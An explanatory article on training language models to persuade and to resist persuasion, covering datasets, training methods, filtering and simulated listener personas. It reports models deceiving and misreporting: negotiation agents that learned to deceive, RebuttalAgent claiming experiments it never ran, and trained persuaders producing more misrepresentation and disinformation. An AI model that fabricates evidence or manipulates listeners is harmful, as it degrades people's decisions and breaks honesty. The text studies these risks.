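# Training language models to persuade and to resist persuasion

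## What persuasion training is and the methods it borrows

Persuasion training is further training that makes a language model better at changing what someone believes or does, or at keeping a correct answer when someone argues against it. It mostly uses the methods that turn any language model into a chatbot, but the training material consists of arguments between two parties, and the score usually depends on whether one of them changed their mind.

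Suppose a town plans to close its high street to cars at weekends. A resident rates her agreement with the plan at 40 out of 100, then chats with a language model instructed to persuade her. The model asks what worries her. She says that the shops will miss their deliveries and that her father, who has trouble walking, won't be able to reach the pharmacy. The model replies that vans can still come before 10 a.m. and that drivers with disabled permits keep their access. She then rates her agreement at 55.

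Here the model is the *persuader*, the party trying to change a belief or decision, and the resident is the *listener*. The *belief shift* is 55 minus 40, or 15 points. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, use the same subtraction on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the persuader the "sender" and the listener the "receiver". Other researchers call the listener the "persuadee".

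With human listeners, subtracting the first rating from the second can mislead, because people may rate the same statement differently the second time regardless of what happened in between. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. It therefore compares final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If residents in such a group finished at 44 on average, and those who talked to the model finished at 55, the effect would be 11 points. The experiments found effects of about this size. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likens a shift of around 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

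Either the persuader or the listener can be a model. In much of the training research, the listener is a second language model playing a person, so a 15-point shift in its opinion applies only to the simulation until someone repeats the test with people.

### Changing minds and keeping a correct answer

*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 articles, sorts the field by whether the model persuades, is the target of persuasion, or judges other parties' attempts. The first two roles correspond to the two training goals, persuading and resisting persuasion, which draw on the same transcripts. For example, a conversation in which a user talks an assistant out of a correct drug dosage can be used to train a model to persuade as the user did or to avoid the assistant's mistake.

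The demand for persuaders comes partly from listeners. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that people sign up for coaching, weight management and skills training because they want someone to push them. Charities want donations, health services want patients to stick to a programme, and sellers want sales. In the shopping experiment of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of human participants picked a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search listings. Those chatbots were only instructed to persuade and had no special training. Political campaigns reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

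Bozdag and colleagues describe an older case from 2017, in which Lewis and colleagues trained negotiation agents on the outcome of the deal. These agents bargained better than agents that only imitated human negotiators, but they also learned to deceive.

The other goal, resisting persuasion, matters most for assistants. A user who types "are you sure?" after a correct answer has supplied no evidence, and an assistant that responds by switching to a wrong answer is no help to a user who is mistaken. Resistance also matters for security. Bozdag and colleagues review attacks that reword a forbidden request using techniques from social science, such as appeals to authority, until the model complies.

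Users are often right, so an assistant also needs to accept valid corrections, such as when a user points out a real arithmetic error. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that models trained only to resist got better at rejecting wrong answers but lost much of their ability to accept right ones. In these experiments, language models both made the arguments and responded to them.

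Debate between models requires both persuading and resisting persuasion. In one design that the survey covers, two models with access to a text argue over a question about it, and a human who can't see the text picks the answer. The exchange helps if each model can expose the other's errors. In another design, several models criticise each other's answers over a few rounds before settling on one. These rounds are useful only if the models can change their answers in response to criticism, but a model that gives in at the first objection can lead the group to a wrong answer.

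### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The belief shift in the high-street example is 15 points whether or not the permit scheme exists, even though most people would say the model had wronged the resident if it invented the scheme.

El-Sayed and colleagues try to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. By their definitions, both kinds of output are likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

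They also distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, which is a process harm even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion avoids this harm but can still lead to a harmful outcome. In their example, a system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder.

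The distinction is clear enough in theory, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session, which makes the conversation hard to label. Rapport and personalisation raise a similar difficulty. Mentioning the resident's father is good manners if it leads to a relevant fact about access, but something worse if it serves to frighten her.

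Persuasion with facts is harder to judge than flattery. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims, which looks like rational persuasion at its best. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o, instructed to use information, made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, while conversations across the study averaged nine minutes. The models were offering evidence and argument, but few listeners could scrutinise claims at that rate.

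Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. The 2024 definition requires only that the output misrepresent information in a way likely to damage someone's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later study from some of the same researchers at Google DeepMind, refers to "deliberately" subverting honesty and autonomy. A model that repeats a false statistic it cannot recognise as false arguably manipulates under the first wording but not the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses another test, whether the target is fully aware of the influence, and calls the whole distinction contentious in practice.

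Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They called their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because it counts any change in belief or behaviour, whatever caused it. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The size of a belief shift therefore does not show whether the persuader used manipulation.

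Wei and colleagues narrow the problem by giving the persuader a fixed list of evidence, so that an auditor can look for *fabricated claims*, which are statements presented as evidence but not supported by the list. Checking for these is much easier than judging whether someone's autonomy suffered. But the check misses persuaders who frighten or mislead a listener using only true statements, so Wei and colleagues track coercive tactics separately.

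Research on resistance mostly classifies arguments by what they push the listener toward. *Misleading persuasion* pushes a listener away from a correct answer or a safe choice, while *corrective persuasion* pushes a listener from a wrong answer to the correct one. Neither term describes the method, so misleading persuasion can come from an honest person with bad information, and corrective persuasion can involve lying.

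### Four training tools and the data they need

A base model, meaning a language model that has had only its first training, does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large base model completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and an international convention on plant varieties. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) corrects this by training the model on complete examples of good replies until it produces similar ones. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction to language models for researchers, early systems such as InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 examples written by people, while modern ones often use millions, many written by models.

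For persuasion, the examples are conversations that succeeded. Hackenburg and colleagues selected 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment, all with human listeners. Our resident's chat, with its 15 points, might qualify. The method's weakness is that the model learns to copy the whole conversation without being shown which sentences persuaded the listener, and it never sees the conversations that failed. It also learns to copy any false claims, including the permit scheme if that was invented.

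*Preference optimisation* trains on failures as well as successes, using pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. For the worry about the father, the preferred reply might explain the permit scheme and the rejected one might tell the resident not to fuss. The common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The label can come from a person's taste, from the belief shift that followed, or from an answer key. An answer key makes the method useful for teaching resistance, because the preferred reply can be the one that keeps a correct answer when a user attacks it or accepts a user's correction when it is valid.

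A *reward model* is a separate model that learns to predict a score for a reply. In ordinary chatbot training, it learns from thousands of comparisons in which people ranked one answer above another. Persuasion researchers can instead train it on measured changes in people's views. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations between GPT-4o and people to predict, at each turn, how far a reply would shift the person's view. They then had the persuading model draft at least 12 replies per turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This method doesn't require retraining the persuading model, so it also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't access. But the reward model's predictions may be poor for people or topics unlike those in its training data.

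*Reinforcement learning* trains the model on its own attempts instead of stored replies. Each attempt receives a score, and the model is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, here usually a whole conversation, is called a *rollout*. Training requires starting situations, something that responds to the model, and a scoring rule. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court, dating from 1674 to 1913. The model in training argued as prosecutor, and a second language model played the juror. After three exchanges, the score was based mainly on how much the juror's stated probability of conviction had risen. Their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each attempt against other attempts at the same case.

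Training can score a conversation once, by how it ended (an *outcome reward*), or score each turn (a *process reward*). Scoring each turn gives the model more information about which turns helped or hurt, but it requires some way to estimate what the listener thinks partway through.

The classic recipe that Lambert describes is supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model on preferences, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. DPO skips the last two steps. Persuasion researchers often start with a model already trained using some version of this recipe and add one more round of training.

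Lambert also describes a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Training a model to keep correct answers fits that pattern fairly well if the questions have known answers. Training a persuader on belief shift is only superficially similar, because the change in the listener's beliefs is easy to measure but doesn't show whether the persuader's claims were true.

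### From human fundraisers to simulated listeners

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) introduced PersuasionForGood, the best-known early dataset of persuasive conversations. They recruited 1,285 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and recorded 1,017 conversations in which one worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. Roles were randomly assigned. Persuaders received tips on strategy, while listeners knew only that they would discuss a charity. Everyone filled in questionnaires on personality, moral views, values and decision-making style beforehand and privately entered a donation afterwards; 54% of the listeners gave something. Annotators then labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence with ten strategies, including logical appeals, emotional appeals and "foot-in-the-door", which starts with a small request and builds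 to a larger one. Although the dataset covers a single charity and measures donations rather than changes in belief, it became the standard material for persuasive dialogue systems, and several of the reinforcement-learning projects in Bozdag and colleagues' survey build on it.

Conversations like these are expensive, and a fixed transcript doesn't contain replies to anything new that a model tries in training. Researchers therefore used language models to write dialogues and to play the listener. DailyPersuasion, a later dataset, consists of model-written dialogues on everyday matters. In a sample printed in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), one colleague tells another that unnamed "recent studies" put the effect of political events on growth rates at up to 5%. Training on such dialogues could teach a model to cite studies without naming them. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for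 Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) kept the charity task but added 1,000 simulated dialogues with a language model as the listener. In its printed example, the listener behaves little like a Mechanical Turk worker reluctant to give up pay. It calls the appeal "a fantastic opportunity", and when the persuader asks for an amount, it responds as a fundraiser would, by asking whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today". *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that simulated listeners without a designed psychology tend to be too compliant or arbitrarily stubborn, and *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that language models with ordinary prompts fail to reproduce how human beliefs change over a conversation.

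## Generating synthetic conversations to train on

Persuasion training needs conversations and a record of how much each one changed the listener's mind. Online arguments are plentiful, but participants seldom record how much they agreed with a claim before and after.

The closest thing to a natural record of persuasion is ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. In *PerSo*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) searched almost two years of threads and found 872 cases where the same poster had answered both a reply that won a delta and one that didn't. They also required the winning reply to have more upvotes and both of the poster's answers to be fairly long, so a looser search would find more. But in the 200 threads they sampled for their benchmark, winning replies averaged 242 words and losing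 ones 155, so a model trained on such pairs might learn little more than to write longer replies.

Recording paid participants, as Wang and colleagues did for their charity dataset, covers few situations. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024) note in *Persuading across Diverse Domains* that it would be hard to recruit a father and his rebellious daughter to argue about her conflicts at school. Privacy concerns also kept an earlier collection of debt-warning conversations from being published. Generating conversations with language models avoids both problems, and developers can get ratings from a simulated listener whenever they want.

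### From a scenario to a training record

Suppose a developer wants a model that can persuade people to take basic safety measures at home. A language model writes a scenario in which Dev rents a flat with a gas boiler and no carbon monoxide alarm, and his sister Maya thinks he should buy one. The developer adds facts that Maya may use, such as the £20 price and the risk of false alarms if the alarm is too close to a cooker. Dev also has a background that the persuader can't see, which is that an alarm in his old flat kept going off. Many pipelines expand this background into a full persona.

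The persuader then needs a goal, which in this example is to get Dev to buy an alarm this week. A specific goal makes scoring easier because a judge can check whether Dev agreed to it.

Before each of Maya's turns, the persuader model writes down what Dev seems to care about and picks a strategy. This appears to help a little. In *SAD* (2026), which introduces a dataset of debate dialogues, giving a small Llama model a strategy raised its automated persuasiveness score from 1.33 to 1.46. After fine-tuning, giving it a strategy raised the score from 1.77 to 1.94.

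Two models then hold a conversation, one playing Maya and the other Dev. (Some researchers generate a tree of alternative replies instead.) The model playing Dev rates its willingness to buy an alarm at 30 out of 100 before the conversation and 70 after it, a belief shift of 40 points. Other pipelines use a separate model, instead of ratings, to judge which of two conversations went better.

Filtering removes conversations that ignore the scenario or in which a character drops out of role, and often those that failed to persuade. People may also edit the text, as they did with the model-written motor-insurance dialogues in *PersuaRL* (2026). Finally, the developer cuts each conversation into records, one for each of Maya's turns:

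| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: scenario and goal | Dev has a gas boiler and no carbon monoxide alarm. Persuade him to buy one this week. An alarm costs £20. Alarms can misfire near a cooker. |
| Input: conversation so far | Maya has suggested an alarm. Dev has answered that his last one never shut up. |
| Target: analysis | Dev minds the noise more than the cost. |
| Target: strategy | Answer the objection, then offer help. |
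| Target: reply | "That would drive me mad too. They can misfire near a cooker, so we'll keep this one well away from yours. It's £20 and I'll fit it on Saturday." |
| Kept for filtering | Simulated listener's willingness: 30 before, 70 after |

In fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the three target rows from the two input rows.

### DailyPersuasion and PersuGPT

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4 to build DailyPersuasion, a dataset of 13,000 scenarios in about 35 domains and some 76,000 conversations (the paper's introduction says 78,000). When GPT-4 was asked only to invent scenarios, it kept returning to topics such as fitness, so the researchers picked 128 keywords by hand, had GPT-4 expand them to 580, and combined them in pairs. Given "Cooking & stress relief", GPT-4 wrote a story about a stressed roommate living on instant noodles. Annotators found 81 of 100 sampled scenarios reasonable.

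GPT-4 then wrote about 50 short strategies for each scenario, following a guide inspired by the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, such as scarcity and authority. In the conversations, it annotated each of the persuader's turns with the listener's apparent intent and the strategy chosen in response.

A single copy of GPT-4 wrote both sides of each conversation as a third-person story, unlike in the alarm example. Two copies playing the roles had produced stiff dialogue, in which the rebellious daughter might say that she was an AI assistant and did not get into conflicts. Annotators judged 96% of the story-style conversations natural and faithful to the scenario, compared with 84% of the role-played ones.

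When a single writer produces both sides of a conversation, it knows the persuader's plan while writing the listener's lines, so the plan can leak into them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Should be Double-Blind*, describe a traveller who prefers popular attractions but abruptly complains about crowds, because the persuader's assigned strategy is to avoid tourist areas. When GPT-3.5 checked for such leaks, 78.6% of sampled DailyPersuasion dialogues passed, compared with 97.8% of the human charity conversations in PersuasionForGood. The instructions to GPT-4 probably made the listeners even easier to persuade. They describe a qualified listener as one who "can guide the persuader to deliver excellent persuasive speech". They also contain a slot named "success_or_not", which suggests that GPT-4 knew the ending in advance.

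Zhang and colleagues' own dataset of 6,275 dialogues uses separate models for the persuader and the listener, and 95.6% of its dialogues passed. But information about the listener still leaks to the persuader. An observer model compares the persuader's guess about the listener's beliefs and desires with the actual ones, which are hidden from the persuader, then corrects any mistake and has the persuader write the dialogue again. The persuader in the finished dialogues can therefore show more insight into the listener than the conversation alone would have given it.

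Jin and colleagues trained their persuader, PersuGPT, from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 of the scenarios taught it to write its analysis and strategy before each reply. They also fine-tuned a LLaMA model to simulate the listener. For preference optimisation, PersuGPT generated two replies at the same point in a conversation and continued each for several turns with the simulated listener. GPT-4 compared the two continuations after each added turn. The researchers used a weighted sum of its judgements, with early turns counting more, to choose which reply DPO would favour. Human labellers agreed with GPT-4 on 85 of 100 pairs.

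The evaluation used unseen scenarios. ChatGPT compared each model's replies with those of GPT-4 using the same planning step, and human annotators rated replies from 1 to 5.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 with planning | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no further training | 20.1% | 2.35 |
| Fine-tuned on the dialogues only | 46.7% | 4.19 |
| Fine-tuned with analysis and strategy | 47.8% | 4.22 |
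| PersuGPT (preference optimisation added) | 60.4% | 4.35 |
| GPT-4 with planning | – | 4.17 |

Nearly all of PersuGPT's improvement in human ratings came from imitating GPT-4's dialogues. The planning notes added 0.03 points and preference optimisation another 0.13. The annotators graded single replies in conversations they weren't part of, so the results don't show whether PersuGPT changes anyone's mind.

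### RebuttalAgent and the invented experiment

Academic peer review produces many real arguments, as reviewers list a paper's faults and its authors answer in a rebuttal. In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) used GPT-4.1 to split an existing collection of reviews and rebuttals into more than 200,000 pairs, each with one comment and the authors' response. They selected 70,000 comments, 60,000 by category and 10,000 at random, to build their dataset, RebuttalBench.

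Several teacher models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, then wrote an analysis, a strategy and a response for each reviewer comment. In the analysis, they classified the comment and estimated the reviewer's likely verdict, attitude, main concern and expertise. They based the strategy on the analysis and the response on the strategy. The models had access to relevant paragraphs of the paper and the authors' real answer.

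He and colleagues left out comments that require new experiments, such as a demand to compare the method with another one, so that the model wouldn't learn to make up results. In *Paper2Rebuttal*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that fine-tuning on real rebuttals teaches a model to memorise experimental outcomes from other papers, and so to fabricate. Their system, a different one also called RebuttalAgent, lists the missing experiments as tasks for the authors and puts placeholders in the draft.

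Leaving out those comments did not solve the problem. In one of He and colleagues' showcase examples, a reviewer asks how a paper defines its "canonical space" and whether the choice affects performance. The trained model replies that "we have conducted additional experiments" and reports results, though it had run no experiments. A filter for comments that request experiments could easily miss ones like this, which doesn't explicitly ask for any. The teachers' access to the real answers may have contributed. When authors had reported a new result, a teacher could repeat it truthfully, but the student had to learn to produce the same sentence without the source.

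Training began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on nearly 69,000 records. GRPO followed, with five attempts per comment. The fine-tuned model itself graded each attempt on reasoning, response quality and distance from stock templates, each with a weight of 0.3. A simple format check made up the remaining 0.1 of the score.

On 6,000 test comments, RebuttalAgent averaged 9.42 out of 10, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 9.21 and the original Qwen3-8B at 7.96. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 8.27. The same base model fine-tuned directly on authors' real rebuttals scored only 6.35, worse than before training, which is strong evidence for rewriting the data. However, these scores came from a model that the researchers had trained partly on GPT-4.1's polished responses as examples of the highest standard. With GPT-5 as judge, o3 scored 8.64 and RebuttalAgent 7.83. Three experienced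 researchers, grading 100 comments blind, preferred RebuttalAgent by 9.57 to 9.26. None of these graders was the reviewer whom the reply had to persuade, and they would have struggled to tell whether a claimed experiment had taken place, even though the grading rubric gives credit for "specific actions taken".

### What filtering by success keeps

A conversation can succeed by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a gambling game. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If both actions appear equally often in the training data and a developer keeps only the runs that paid 1, a third of those runs are gambles. A model that imitates them gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the first action would have earned it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the filter removes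 every losing run.

Their theorem says when imitation of selected runs is safe. Given everything that has happened so far, the environment's next response must be equally likely whether or not one also knows the final outcome:

p(next response | history) = p(next response | history, outcome)

In persuasion, the "environment" is the listener, and the outcome is the listener's opinion. Conversations that end in agreement contain more receptive replies than conversations in general, so the condition almost never holds. To fix this, Paster and colleagues group runs by what the agent did and label each run with its group's average result. In our example, that would mean trying Maya's approach on many versions of Dev and keeping it only if it works on average.

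Easy listeners distort the data in a similar way. Suppose 500 easy simulated listeners agree 80% of the time and 500 stubborn ones agree 10% of the time, whatever the persuader does. The filter keeps 400 conversations with the first group and 50 with the second. Nearly nine in ten training examples then feature someone who was likely to agree anyway, and few show what might work on a sceptic.

Filtering by belief shift can also keep dishonest conversations. Suppose that in another attempt Maya tells Dev that "studies show" one rented flat in five leaks carbon monoxide, which appears nowhere in her facts, and his willingness rises to 80. A filter for large belief shifts keeps this conversation, and a filter for the largest shift selects it over the honest one. If 200 of 1,000 conversations contain a fabricated claim, and fabrication raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, the filter keeps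 320 honest conversations and 120 dishonest ones. The dishonest share rises from 20% to 27%. It would stay at 20% if fabrication made no difference, and would fall only if listeners caught the lie and held it against the persuader. A developer who wants demonstrations without fabricated claims therefore has to check the claims separately.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of selection. Two small open models wrote pairs of sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas, and each model then trained on the messages that the majority preferred. GPT-4o checked the output for five kinds of harmful content, including misrepresentation and disinformation. Across the two models, nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the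 product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate with the simulated customers barely changed. The one rate that fell was Llama's disinformation on social media, from 7.78% to 6.64%. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the increase came from selecting winners.

### Narrow variety and the teacher's habits

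A student model learns its teacher's habits even when the training conversations aren't filtered for success. One such habit in DailyPersuasion is citing unnamed studies, which the strategy labels may reinforce. In one training example, David wants his colleague Emily to plan a project before starting work. The chosen strategy is "Use data-driven examples", and David tells her that "studies show" a minute of planning can save up to ten minutes of work.

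The teacher's pacing also carries over. Conversations in DailyPersuasion average about five exchanges, half as many as in the human charity dataset, and the persuader's turns are much longer, at 40 words compared with 23. DailyPersuasion has 229,598 different strategy labels, 97% of which appear fewer than ten times, but thousands of different labels can still lead to the same cheerful writing.

A judge with similar preferences may reward these habits. As Jin and colleagues fine-tuned PersuGPT on more of the human charity conversations, its replies became more like the human ones, and its win rate with ChatGPT as judge fell from 82.2% to 55.0%. They suggest that PersuGPT may have lost some general persuasiveness, or that ChatGPT may prefer the earlier style.

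He and colleagues mixed teacher models to vary the style, but reinforcement learning made the replies uniform again. Without the reward for avoiding templates, their model thanked the reviewer, announced that it had "taken the following actions", and listed much the same clarification four times under different headings. With the reward, the prose became more natural, but the answer to the reviewer's question also changed. Asked whether an algorithm must start again when new evidence variables come in, the model answered yes in the templated reply and no in the natural one. The template reward did not check which answer was correct.

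## Simulated listeners with personas and personalities

A language model told only to play Dev, a tenant without a carbon monoxide alarm, gets no guidance on how stubborn Dev should be. Researchers have found such simulated listeners both too easy and too hard to persuade. In *Ψ-Bench*, a test of how well models persuade simulated people, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) call models "overly easy to influence", so they added a line to every profile about resisting other people's views, advice or requests. In *MADS*, a Baidu system that simulates sales conversations (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the simulated customers tended to refuse unless the prompt defined what counted as acceptance. Either tendency makes Dev's answer weak evidence of which of his sister's arguments were good.

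A *persona* is a written profile that the simulated listener must act out, meant to give the listener reasons for its responses. For example, Dev refuses to buy an alarm because his last one kept going off, so an argument that addresses false alarms should persuade him, but one about price shouldn't. Researchers disagree about what a profile must contain to make a listener respond to arguments this way.

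### The Big Five and the MBTI

Most personality researchers use the *Big Five* traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists arrived at them by studying which descriptions of people tend to go together. Everyone gets a score on each trait, and most people are in the middle. Adults' scores are fairly stable over the years and modestly predict outcomes such as job performance. Critics object that the traits describe people without explaining them, and a broad trait does little to predict how someone will react to one argument.

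The *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types using four either-or choices, such as introvert or extravert and thinking or feeling. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based it on Carl Jung's ideas. It is popular with employers, but research psychologists mostly think poorly of it. Since many people score near the middle of its scales, a few different answers can change their type, and many get a different result when they retake it weeks later. The scales overlap with all of the Big Five but neuroticism, so the main objection is to using them to sort people into types.

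A weak test of human personality could still provide useful labels for prompting a language model, if those labels change the model's behavior.

### Trait labels in MADS

Li and colleagues gave each simulated insurance customer an age, job, income and other details, plus a random zodiac sign or MBTI type. They prompted the model to infer the customer's personality from the "commonly accepted" traits of that label. The label alone is enough to specify a personality because models are trained on so much text about what Scorpios, for example, are supposedly like.

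To measure variety, a second model labelled the customer's attitude at each turn with one of 16 states, ranging from refusal to acceptance. Li and colleagues then calculated how unpredictable the next attitude was, given the current one:

H(i) = −Σ T(i, j) ln T(i, j)

Here T(i, j) is the share of times that attitude i led to attitude j, and the sum runs over every j. The average over all 16 attitudes is 0 if each one always leads to the same next attitude, and about 2.77 if every attitude is equally likely to follow. Customers with only demographic details scored 1.30. Adding a zodiac sign raised this to 1.76 (a 35% increase), and adding an MBTI type raised it to 1.81 (40%).

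This shows that labels make the data more varied, but a listener whose attitude changed at random would get the highest score. Zodiac signs don't predict people's personalities, so they make a good control, although Li and colleagues did not intend them as one. The signs added almost as much variety as MBTI types did.

One of the printed conversations suggests that a listener can also ignore the details in its profile. The customer is a chemical technician with an income of 2,500–3,999 yuan, presumably per month. The policy costs 288 yuan a month, or 7–12% of that. He says this "isn't expensive", that he needs to talk to his family, and asks for contact details, which counts as an acceptance. He also never asks for the source of the selling model's claim that chemical workers have a 40% higher risk of respiratory disease.

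Baidu later used a speech model trained with MADS in real insurance marketing. The conversion rate rose to 2.24%, from 1.83% with an older system that joined a text agent to a speech synthesiser, or about four more customers per thousand. The increase can't be credited to the personas, because the type of model changed along with the training data, and Li and colleagues didn't test a speech model trained on customers without personality labels. Nobody checked whether the simulated customers behaved like real ones, either.

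### Estimated traits in the persuader

Zeng and colleagues' persuader estimates the listener's personality traits and uses the estimate to choose its next strategy. The listener has no assigned persona.

The estimate relies on questionnaires that the human participants in PersuasionForGood filled in, which include the Big Five. The questionnaires provide 25 numerical measures and seven categories, and each category becomes eight numbers, for a total of 25 + 7 × 8 = 81 numbers per person. A small network learned to predict all 81 from a short exchange and makes a new prediction at every turn. The persuader's policy (the part that reinforcement learning trains) receives this estimate, along with 384 numbers for the conversation, and picks one of 27 strategies. For example, it might learn to use a logical appeal with donors who seem to make decisions carefully.

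A human donor's traits would stay the same during a ten-turn chat while the estimate of them improved. But the simulated donor was a Mistral model that only continued the conversation, so it had no true personality to estimate, and its apparent personality could drift.

Persuaders that received the trait estimate generally earned more reward in simulated conversations, but no human donor talked to the trained persuader. The rewards were predictions from models trained on the human conversations, and the predictions were poor. The agreement predictor explained 1.5% of the variation among human participants, which Zeng and colleagues could not distinguish from zero, and the donation predictor explained 15.5%. The trait estimates correlated with people's questionnaire answers but left much of the variation unexplained.

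### Resistance profiles in PersuArena

PersuArena, the simulator introduced in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, replaces general personality with a specific reason for saying no. Each listener has one of four resistance types, which the persuader has to discover:

| Resistance type | Why the listener refuses | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched belief | Is certain of a view | Strong evidence |
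| Identity threat | Sees the position as part of who they are | A way to change without losing face |
| Autonomy resistance | Dislikes pressure, however good the argument | A free choice |
| Ambivalent avoidance | Wants things that conflict | Help with naming and settling the conflict |

The design also includes three ways for a persuader to lose progress. Orders and repeated arguments increase the listener's resistance, which psychologists call *reactance*. If the persuader uses a strategy more than twice without progress, that strategy should permanently stop working on that listener (*saturation*). Trust is supposed to fall faster after a bad move than it rises after a good one.

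At each turn, the listener goes through a series of checks in a fixed order. It ends the conversation if the persuader's last two turns added nothing new, makes no decision if the persuader has not yet made a concrete request, and rejects anything outside its values. After these checks, it considers whether the persuader has dealt with its concerns. It can accept, accept on one condition, reject, keep talking or leave without deciding.

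All of this is text in a prompt. The software keeps no running score for trust or reactance, so the listener model has to reread the conversation and apply the instructions itself. The researchers found that listeners became less receptive after at least 15% of turns, whichever model was persuading. They measured this using the listener model's own yes-or-no answers to questions about the conversation. Listeners can evidently be put off, but this result doesn't show that saturation works as designed or that trust falls faster than it rises.

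One of the 120 test profiles looks like this, in shortened form:

| Part of the profile | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | A hospital has adopted a new sepsis warning protocol. Its chief medical officer, Elena Hartley, must get Marcus Webb to use it before an accreditation review in six weeks. |
| Public description | Webb, 59, is head of critical care and a published sepsis researcher. He helped to develop the protocol that he uses now. |
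| Secret | His protocol contributed to two complications last year. He fears that a change would reopen the internal review. |
| Resistance | Entrenched belief. He attacks the trial statistics and says that the trial patients differ from his. Any sign of an administrative motive makes him angrier. |
| Motivation | Avoiding harm, acting on his values; high stakes |
| Trust in Hartley | Moderate in her ability and integrity, low in her goodwill |

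Hartley knows that the accreditation body has already flagged Webb's unit and that the hospital could lose its top trauma status. This is her strongest argument and the one most likely to provoke him.

If Hartley instead shows Webb a new analysis in which the protocol saved lives among patients like his, he should test the statistics and then start to change his mind, because his stated objection was that the trial patients were different. If his resistance type were autonomy resistance and the rest of his profile stayed the same, he would object that administrators were telling him how to run his unit. The same analysis doesn't address that objection, and he should become more resistant if Hartley keeps citing it. She would do better to offer him a trial period on terms that he sets.

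In one printed conversation, a lab manager wants an autonomy-resistant scientist to replicate a result before publishing it. The scientist becomes more open after the manager suggests a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and accepts once the manager lets the scientist set the terms. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the manager, it reframed the request four times, and the scientist was still promising to review the plan when the conversation ended.

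If the profiles controlled the listeners' behaviour, the same resistance types should be hard whichever model plays them. The researchers tested this with 60 profiles, three listener models and one persuader that they had trained inside PersuArena. These are the shares of listeners who fully accepted:

| Listener model | Entrenched belief | Identity threat | Autonomy resistance | Ambivalent avoidance |
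|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 65.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% |

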